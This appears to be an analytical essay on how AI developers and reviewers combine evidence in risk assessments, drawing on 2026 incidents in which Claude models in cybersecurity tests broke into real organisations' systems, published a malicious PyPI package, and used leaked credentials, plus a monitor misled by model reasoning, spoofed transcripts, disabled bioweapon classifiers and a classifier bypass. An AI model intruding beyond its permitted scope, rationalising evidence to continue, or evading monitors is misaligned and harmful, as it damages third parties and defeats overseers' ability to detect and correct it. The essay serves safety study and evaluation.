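In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

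All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions.

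In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter its database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

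The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 committed a fourth intrusion. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to stop didn't work. It then took over a third party's machine.

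Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it considered the behaviour misaligned. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Investigators can therefore find an incident and still misjudge what it shows about the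 model.

### How likely the scans were to find an incident

Nobody noticed any of the four intrusions while they were happening. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach about the first three incidents hadn't detected them. The January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months. With four independent incidents and no detections, the 95% upper bound on *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The shortcut of 3/*n* doesn't work for such a small sample. The bound errs on the high side because it leaves out any incident that remains undiscovered.

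Searching past transcripts worked much better, but it is hard to tell by how much. The first scan found three of the four known incidents. It missed the fourth because it never examined the right transcripts, so judging transcripts more accurately would not have helped. The larger scan found all four, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed that scan. Even if the four had been a fair test, a scan that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such incidents.

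The figure of 481 million also makes the record look stronger than it is. Dividing three by 481 million gives an upper bound of one incident in 160 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity to attack a real system. The relevant denominator is the number of runs that had an open connection and a reason to use it. Even the 141,006 runs in the first scan may not all have had an open connection. Zvi writes as if they did, but Anthropic describes them as runs in which Claude could have obtained open internet access.

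The limit on hidden incidents depends on the scan's chance of catching each one, not on the number of transcripts. Finding no other severe intrusions in the large scan is compatible with about three more if the scan had a 90% chance of catching each one, and with about thirty if it had a 10% chance.

An Anthropic experiment shows how *q* can fall just when a model is behaving badly. Researchers ran the company's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that model's incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The monitor would have caught the research model's intrusion, but probably only because that model described the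 harm it had done. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

A scan also depends on accurate transcripts. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found 7% of the transcripts it examined at OpenAI were spoofed. If agents falsify the transcripts that would reveal serious incidents, a scan may miss far more than 7% of those incidents.

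Developers could measure *q* directly by hiding invented intrusions among real transcripts and counting how many a scan finds. If the scan found all of 300 varied cases, the rule of three would put its miss rate for cases of that kind below about 1%. Someone other than the scan's designers would need to write the cases, because the designers would test only for incidents they had already imagined.

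### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

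For those eleven months, *q* was close to zero. A report that nobody had detected misuse on the platforms would have been true but almost worthless as evidence. Someone who believed that the classifiers were running might even have taken the lack of detections as evidence that they worked.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The check raised *q* from almost zero to the share of real misuse that Sonnet 5 would detect, which the exercise didn't measure.

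If Sonnet 5 would have caught 90% of misuse, the clean result is compatible with about three undetected cases among 133 million exchanges. Even one successful attempt to build a biological weapon could kill many people. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The company said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed without its knowledge. It also revised its February assessment, which had not considered these platforms, raising its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It made the change because it had learned that a safeguard had been missing without anyone noticing, although no new harm had come to light.

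The gap also weakens the red-team evidence. Red-teaming a classifier measures how hard it is to get a dangerous request past it, but not how often it is switched off. Zvi observes that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have avoided them rather than found a prompt that fools them. Contractors at several data-labelling firms also avoided classifiers in 2026, when they exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this access from an outside tip.

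### Updating several lines of evidence at once

The intrusions end the clean incident record, but they are also evidence about the tests that failed to predict them, so the other evidence needs reassessing too. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When researchers built one after the intrusions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. They could easily produce the behaviour once they knew what to look for, so the main failure was in the choice of tests.

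The evaluations also gave little warning of the misbehaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. Even a good score on tests that barely separate the two versions is therefore weak evidence about this kind of misbehaviour.

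Other evidence depends on the same kind of detection. Claude models reviewed the transcripts in the large scan and in the search for biological misuse, and AI graders scored many of the alignment tests. If an AI reviewer accepts a model's excuse that the situation wasn't real, it may miss bad behavior in an evaluation as well as an incident. The independent reviewers at METR (2026) based some of their confidence in Opus 4.6 on weeks of public deployment without major incidents, before anyone knew about the January intrusion. That intrusion took place in a test, so the deployment record still shows no major incidents, but the detection behind that record now looks less reliable.

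The running example, again with invented numbers, can show the size of such an update. Suppose the developer thinks its detection methods are either good or poor. If they are good, 5% of dangerous models would get past all four lines of evidence because of a shared failure. If they are poor, 50% would. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that they are good, so the overall chance of shared failure, *s*, is 14%. The floor formula then gives a 1.6% probability that the new model is dangerous.

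The developer now discovers that an earlier model had a dangerous tendency that all four lines of evidence missed. Such a miss is ten times as likely if detection is poor, so the probability of poor detection rises from 20% to 71%, and *s* rises from 14% to 37%. The table adds the consequences one at a time.

| Change to the estimate | Probability that the new model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1.6% |
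| The incident record no longer counts as evidence of safety | 1.8% |
| The chance of shared failure also rises to 37% | 4.1% |
| The base rate also rises from 10% to 20% | 8.8% |

Removing the incident record barely changes the estimate. Most of the increase comes from the higher base rate and from having less confidence in the other three results after the discovery, even though the new model's own test results have not changed.

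How much to raise the base rate depends on how closely the incident resembles the danger being estimated. The running example concerns covert sabotage, whereas the Claude models pursued their assigned tasks and didn't hide what they did. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. The intrusions may therefore justify only a small increase in the base rate for sabotage. They can still justify a larger increase in *s*, because a reckless model and a scheming one could both get past testers who hadn't thought of the right situation or monitors that relied on the model's account.

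An incident would have a different effect if the tests had predicted it. In the same example, if the evaluations had already exposed the earlier model's tendency, the probability of poor detection would fall from 20% to 12%, and *s* from 14% to about 10%. The base rate would still rise, but the new model's clean results would be stronger evidence of safety. To make either update, a developer needs a record, written before the incident, of what each line of evidence indicated.

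## Published AI risk assessments: how developers and reviewers combined their evidence

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published assessments of the risk from its own models, each ending in a short verdict. These dated assessments record what the company believed before later incidents, and why. METR has reviewed several of them, sometimes using non-public evidence. Each organisation had to combine many findings into one judgement, and usually expressed it in words rather than as a number.

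### From the pilot to the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote its first assessment as practice for requirements that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied the models in use by summer 2025. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

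Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal stress-testing team the passages it had cut from the public version of its sabotage risk report, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. METR agreed with the report's verdict on sabotage risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied that verdict to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and also to future models within a specified scope. This spares a company that releases models often from starting again each time, but the old verdict is reliable for new models only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

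In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 divided its argument into four claims, which correspond roughly to the quantities in a Bayesian estimate.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Corresponding quantity |
|---|---|
| 1. Earlier models, training incentives and experiments give little reason to expect dangerous goals | Base rate |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts | Likelihood ratio of the clean result |
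| 3. The model could not have undermined that assessment | Chance that a dangerous model would pass anyway |
| 4. Security and monitoring limit the harmful actions it could take | Harm if the model is dangerous after all |

The second claim depends on the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean alignment assessment has a likelihood ratio of 1/20 if the model couldn't undermine it, and that a tenth of dangerous models could. The floor formula then gives a ratio of about 1/7. If half of dangerous models could undermine the assessment, the ratio is only about 1/2, however thorough the assessment was in other ways.

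Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same argument about sabotage and also covers other threats. The verdicts on misalignment changed after that.

| Assessment | Models | Verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
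| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had grown, but not enough to change the word it used to describe the risk level, so it added a comparison with its earlier estimate. Readers could tell that the estimate had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tripled.

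### Risk as a sum of products

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. The report considers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three.

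Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe:

- holding back effort on safety research across many tasks
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- leaving backdoors in code for later misaligned models
- poisoning the data used to train later models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running undetected inside the company's systems
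- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Zvi quotes with approval a definition of misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model carries out in a particular setting, rather than of the model as a whole. The same model may therefore be aligned in one conversation and misaligned in another. For this reason, Anthropic separates pervasive misalignment, which would appear across many kinds of input, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. It also separates misalignment it has already observed from severe misalignment it may have missed.

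The estimate starts by adding three risks:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic argues that its list of threats is sufficient (Claim 7) and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low (Claim 8). It then splits the risk through the eight pathways into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each part is a product:

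risk = probability of the misalignment × harm if nobody stops it × share of the harm left unmitigated

The table shows how Anthropic's claims fill in the products.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
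| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | Included under probability | Low (Claim 5) |

This arrangement shows where the argument is weakest. Known misalignment has already occurred, so the argument for low risk depends entirely on the harm being small and on safeguards. Anthropic says little about what would limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, so there the argument depends mostly on its judgment that such misalignment is improbable.

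### The claim that supports most of the others

None of the products includes Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate models and limit their behaviour. A model with these capabilities could plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence that monitors or researchers would notice.

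Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1 because they rest on something not having been observed. Anthropic has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, and it assumes it would have noticed any. Its alignment assessments offered many chances for misalignment to appear, but a model able to hide its misalignment would have passed. The mitigation claims also depend on Claim 1, because staff can't respond to an action that nobody detects. Claim 1 therefore has a large effect on the final estimate even though it is not in the formula.

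The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. "Harm" is the chance that misalignment would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened. Each cell is the product of the probability of misalignment, the harm and the unmitigated share.

| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% | 100% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.05% |
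| Unknown, pervasive | 2% × 20% × 30% = 0.12% | 10% × 20% × 90% = 1.8% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 2% × 10% = 0.02% | 30% × 2% × 80% = 0.48% |
| Total | 0.15% | 2.33% |

If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 2.33%, or 0.37%. Nearly two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that models have covert capabilities. If stronger evidence for Claim 1 reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 2%, the overall risk would fall to 0.19%.

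An assessor who averaged the probabilities over the two columns, averaged the unmitigated shares in the same way, and then multiplied would get a total of 0.26%, which is too low. The factors rise together because the same hidden ability makes misalignment harder to rule out and harder to stop. Anthropic's product is correct only if the mitigation factor describes what would happen in the cases where the misalignment exists, which are disproportionately cases where models are good at hiding.

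Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its list of limitations. It says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than expected. These four risks are unlikely to be independent. For example, a sudden gain in ability could improve both a model's recognition of tests and its skill at concealment.

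The assessment also includes a review by Claude, which can catch arithmetic errors and gaps in an argument. But the review is a poor check on Claim 1, because if Claude models did have strong covert capabilities, nobody could trust a Claude model's reassurance about them.

### Combining claims expressed in words

Anthropic's argument for Claim 3 is a real example of pooling. Four sub-claims support the conclusion that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely":

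- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately harmful training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that produced these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four inputs, so it can't be an average of them. Anthropic in effect extremized, and whether it should have depends on how much the four sub-claims overlap and on the base rate.

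Suppose two judgements of "unlikely" mean 15% each and two of "somewhat unlikely" mean 30% each, and that each figure is the probability someone would give after seeing only that evidence. Logarithmic pooling gives 22%. If everyone started from a prior of 50% and the evidence is conditionally independent, multiplying the evidence together gives 0.6%, which most people would call very unlikely. The same words imply less evidence when the prior was lower. If it was 30%, the two "somewhat unlikely" judgements equal the prior and so add no evidence, and the result is 6.8%.

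Overlap between the arguments also affects the result. The arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have detected severe misalignment. If they count as one piece of evidence, the result is 3.1% with the higher prior and 15% with the lower one. At 15%, the conclusion should have been "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely".

Claim 5 has the opposite structure, because part of its argument is a chain in which every step must hold. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause certain kinds of harm from inside the company would likely need several attempts, many of those attempts would likely happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would likely catch at least one, and staff would then likely prevent the harm. If "likely" means 80% at each step, given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 41% probability. For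 the whole chain to reach 80%, each step would need a probability of about 95%.

Repeated attempts make detection easier. A monitor that catches only 20% of harmful actions would catch at least one of ten independent attempts 89% of the time. But a model that found a way past the monitor would probably use it every time, and ten attempts would then be little easier to catch than one. The strength of this step again depends on Claim 1.

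### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere reduced its confidence in one of the arguments for Claim 3, that the kind of pervasive misalignment researchers can create deliberately would not arise in ordinary training. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it chose the more cautious of two ratings it considered defensible.

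An incident affects more than one part of the sum. It moves a kind of misalignment from unknown to known, so researchers can study the harm and build safeguards against it, which could lower the risk from this behaviour. It also shows that the earlier search missed something, which should raise the probabilities for the two unknown kinds. A reader who sees only a single rating move from "very low" to "low" can't work out these separate changes.

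The rating also predates some of the evidence. Anthropic published the assessment before reviewing the transcripts of a separate Mythos 5 incident that the UK AI Security Institute had found during its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, concluded that the behaviour in four other intrusions was misaligned, but it also deferred review of that incident.

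Anthropic had also retrospectively raised its February rating because of the gap in its biological-weapons classifiers. The Next Web remarks that one safety report rarely corrects its predecessor. Such corrections are useful for calibration. If later discoveries mostly raise old ratings, the original ratings were too low, and a developer could allow for that in its next one. Two increases in a few months are too few to establish a pattern, especially since reviews usually follow bad news.

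### What an outside review adds

A second organisation's agreement with a developer is new evidence only to the extent that the organisation saw something the developer didn't, or would have noticed a mistake by the developer. METR's reviews varied in both respects.

For its March review of the Opus 4.6 assessment, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other material from Anthropic. METR also had early results from several of its own unpublished evaluations, and had measured the model's time horizon on software tasks, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. This gave METR some basis for judging the model's abilities without relying on Anthropic's tests.

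METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the assessment would have detected misalignment if it was there. METR thought evaluation awareness might have reduced this sensitivity, and it was uncertain about Claim 3, that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment. Weeks of public deployment without a major incident made METR more confident in the verdict.

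An assessment's sensitivity can greatly change the likelihood ratio of a clean result. Suppose 95% of safe models pass an alignment assessment. If the assessment detects 90% of dangerous models, a clean result has a ratio of about 1/10. If evaluation awareness reduces detection to 50%, the ratio is about 1/2. METR could doubt the assessment's sensitivity for this reason and still accept the verdict because the verdict also rested on the model's limited abilities and on safeguards. But a reader who sees only "METR agrees" would miss that one of the verdict's four grounds had become weaker, and that a similar verdict on a stronger model would have to rely more on the other three.

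The October review of the August assessment drew on less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and describe the review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

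Reviewers who read only the developer's account add no new findings, so their agreement doesn't justify extremizing. They can still check the reasoning for errors. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the reviewers' agreement raises the probability that the argument is sound, but doesn't change the risk estimate given that it is sound.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

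A favourable review can be just as informative when the developer could have vetoed its publication. If a reviewer would approve 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1/3, with or without a veto. The approval is less informative if reviewers soften their criticism to avoid a veto, or if the developer can commission several reviews and publish only a good one. With three independent reviews of this quality, a dangerous model would get at least one approval 66% of the time. A reader who saw that approval, and didn't know about the other two reviews, should multiply the odds by about 1/1.5 rather than 1/3.

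### A verdict that was right for other reasons

METR's sharpest published disagreement was about a different threat, the automation of research and development. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating this work was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff about what the model could do.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the survey did not adequately support the verdict. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster,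 when the tools had slowed them by 19%.

METR recommended a larger sample, among other changes, but more respondents would help less than better questions. Colleagues at one company use the same model for similar work and hear the same opinions about it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 16 of them are equivalent to 1.9 independent respondents, and 32 are equivalent to only 1.94. A larger sample also would not correct a question that misleads everyone in the same direction. METR also suggested that Anthropic report further sources of evidence, including earlier signs of AI progress, and this would do more to overcome the limit.

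The reviewers also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had considered the danger from AI fully automating research, but AI could contribute to the same danger by speeding research up substantially before that point. Even perfect survey answers about full automation would not have addressed this gap.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had accumulated since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one of those fields.

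Anthropic and METR both reached a verdict of "very low", but METR gave little weight to the survey and relied on evidence Anthropic hadn't used. Their agreement therefore supports the verdict more strongly than a second reading of the survey would have. It does not support the method behind Anthropic's verdict, and Anthropic could not rely on that method for the next model. The absence of public reports is better evidence about some fields than others. People would probably have noticed if a model had taken over research in an academic field, but a company that had automated its own laboratory might have kept quiet.

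### A number close to its threshold

By August the question had changed from whether AI could automate research to how much it was speeding research up. Anthropic's policy set a threshold at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. In the public version of its assessment, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

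Both descriptions are consistent with the estimate, but they suggest different decisions. If the central estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is wide, the chance of being above the threshold is not far below one half. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" places the best guess below the threshold but leaves out how close it is. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

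METR based that review on far more access than it had in October. Between August and the end of October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and conversations with researchers. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Learning that the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

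The evidence behind that judgement came in several forms, which Brinsa describes:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Trend in a combined index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same trend under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Informal staff polls about personal productivity | About 12 times faster at their own work |
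| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

No pooling formula would have combined these estimates correctly, because the polls measure a different quantity. A researcher who writes experiments 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run to finish. The geometric mean of 12 and 1.9 is 4.8, which does not estimate either quantity. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and stayed close to the benchmark trend. It also widened the trend's interval, because the original interval covered the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include.

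Whether the threshold was crossed also depends on whether it applies to total progress or only to AI's contribution. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in October. If progress had doubled and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. METR remarked that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). It did convey its uncertainty by giving a range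 of 1.3 to 3.

### Other developers and the European code

METR also assessed several companies together in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined rogue deployment, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the study covered the same four weeks at each company. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

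Using one reviewer and one period makes the four companies' assessments easier to compare than if each company chose its own dates, definitions and rating words. It could also help estimate base rates, because four companies produce more experience than one. But any blind spot of METR's would affect every company's result, so agreement across the four would be weak evidence that its method was sound.

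OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly combined evidence to judge whether a model has reached a set threshold, rather than to estimate its overall risk. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in a field such as biology, and then whether its safeguards are sufficient for that level. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI applied the "High" safeguards for biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

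A threshold simplifies the decision, because the company only has to judge whether a model is above or below it. An alert threshold also provides a margin for tests that understate ability. But an above-or-below answer leaves out how strong the evidence is, just as "less than two" did for research speed, and it doesn't distinguish models just below every threshold from models far below. Staying below every threshold also doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. If a company accepted a 1% chance of missing a dangerous ability in each of five fields, and the errors were independent, it would have a 4.9% chance of missing at least one.

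The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a qualitative score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines a word for probability with a word for impact, or numerical ranges. Signatories must also define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for the limits of their evaluations and safeguards.

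The requirement for a margin is hard to apply when risk levels are stated in words. If the acceptable limit is "low" and the estimate is "very low", the gap might be wide enough for a threefold error or a thousandfold one. With the invented figures above, a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false raised the risk by a factor of 2.5, so a developer that had first assumed the claim was true would need a margin of at least 2.5 times for this assumption alone.

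### Words or numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that they don't hide how subjective the inputs are. Nobody has observed enough dangerous AI models to learn how often they pass an alignment assessment, so a figure such as 0.37% would come from a series of guesses. Readers may remember the figure and forget the guesses, especially once it appears beside a legal limit. A developer that knows the limit can also adjust the inputs until the result falls below it, using only values that look reasonable. In the example above, cutting the unmitigated share of unknown pervasive misalignment from 30% to 20% reduces the total from 0.15% to 0.11% when Claim 1 is true. Graydon and Holloway found comparable problems in published methods for calculating confidence, where small changes in how an argument was written could reverse the answer.

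Describing risk in words rather than as a probability also keeps attention on the reasoning. METR's most useful criticisms concerned a survey's framing, a missing pathway to harm and the sensitivity of an assessment, and none of them needed a probability. Similarly, in Assurance 2.0, assessors check whether an argument is sound before anyone calculates confidence in it.

However, verbal ratings still involve subjective numbers, because readers supply their own. On the standard scale for US intelligence analysts, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A reader who applied that scale to Claim 3 would accept up to a 20% chance of unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which is probably not what Anthropic meant. The invented example assumed a 2% chance, which made the risk from this source 0.12%. A 5% chance would make it 0.3%, and a 20% chance would make it 1.2%.

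"Very low" is also ambiguous because it can describe either the probability or the risk. A total of 0.15% is a small probability, but if it were an annual figure, it would be 15,000 times the one-in-ten-million limit in the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Readers who agree on the facts might therefore disagree about whether the risk is very low or intolerable.

The stronger objection is that verbal ratings can't be combined reliably. Checking whether "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" together justify "very unlikely" requires at least rough probabilities and a prior. Without numbers, readers also can't see that four "likely" steps may be unlikely to all happen. Anthropic's August assessment already has the structure of a calculation, with sums, products and claims about each factor, but it leaves out the numbers a critic would need to test it. Verbal ratings are also hard to score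 afterwards. If a developer rates the risk from each of twenty models "very low" and one of them causes serious harm, nobody can say whether the ratings were wrong.

Developers can give numbers without implying precision. METR's estimate of research speed included a central value, a wide range and a note that the team disagreed, which made it more informative than Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was below two. A developer could do the same for each claim in a risk assessment, using a range such as 1–5% for "very unlikely", and give separate total risk estimates for the cases where the assessment's main assumption holds and where it fails. The ranges would often span two verbal ratings, as Anthropic's August verdict did, since the company thought either "very low" or "low" was defensible.
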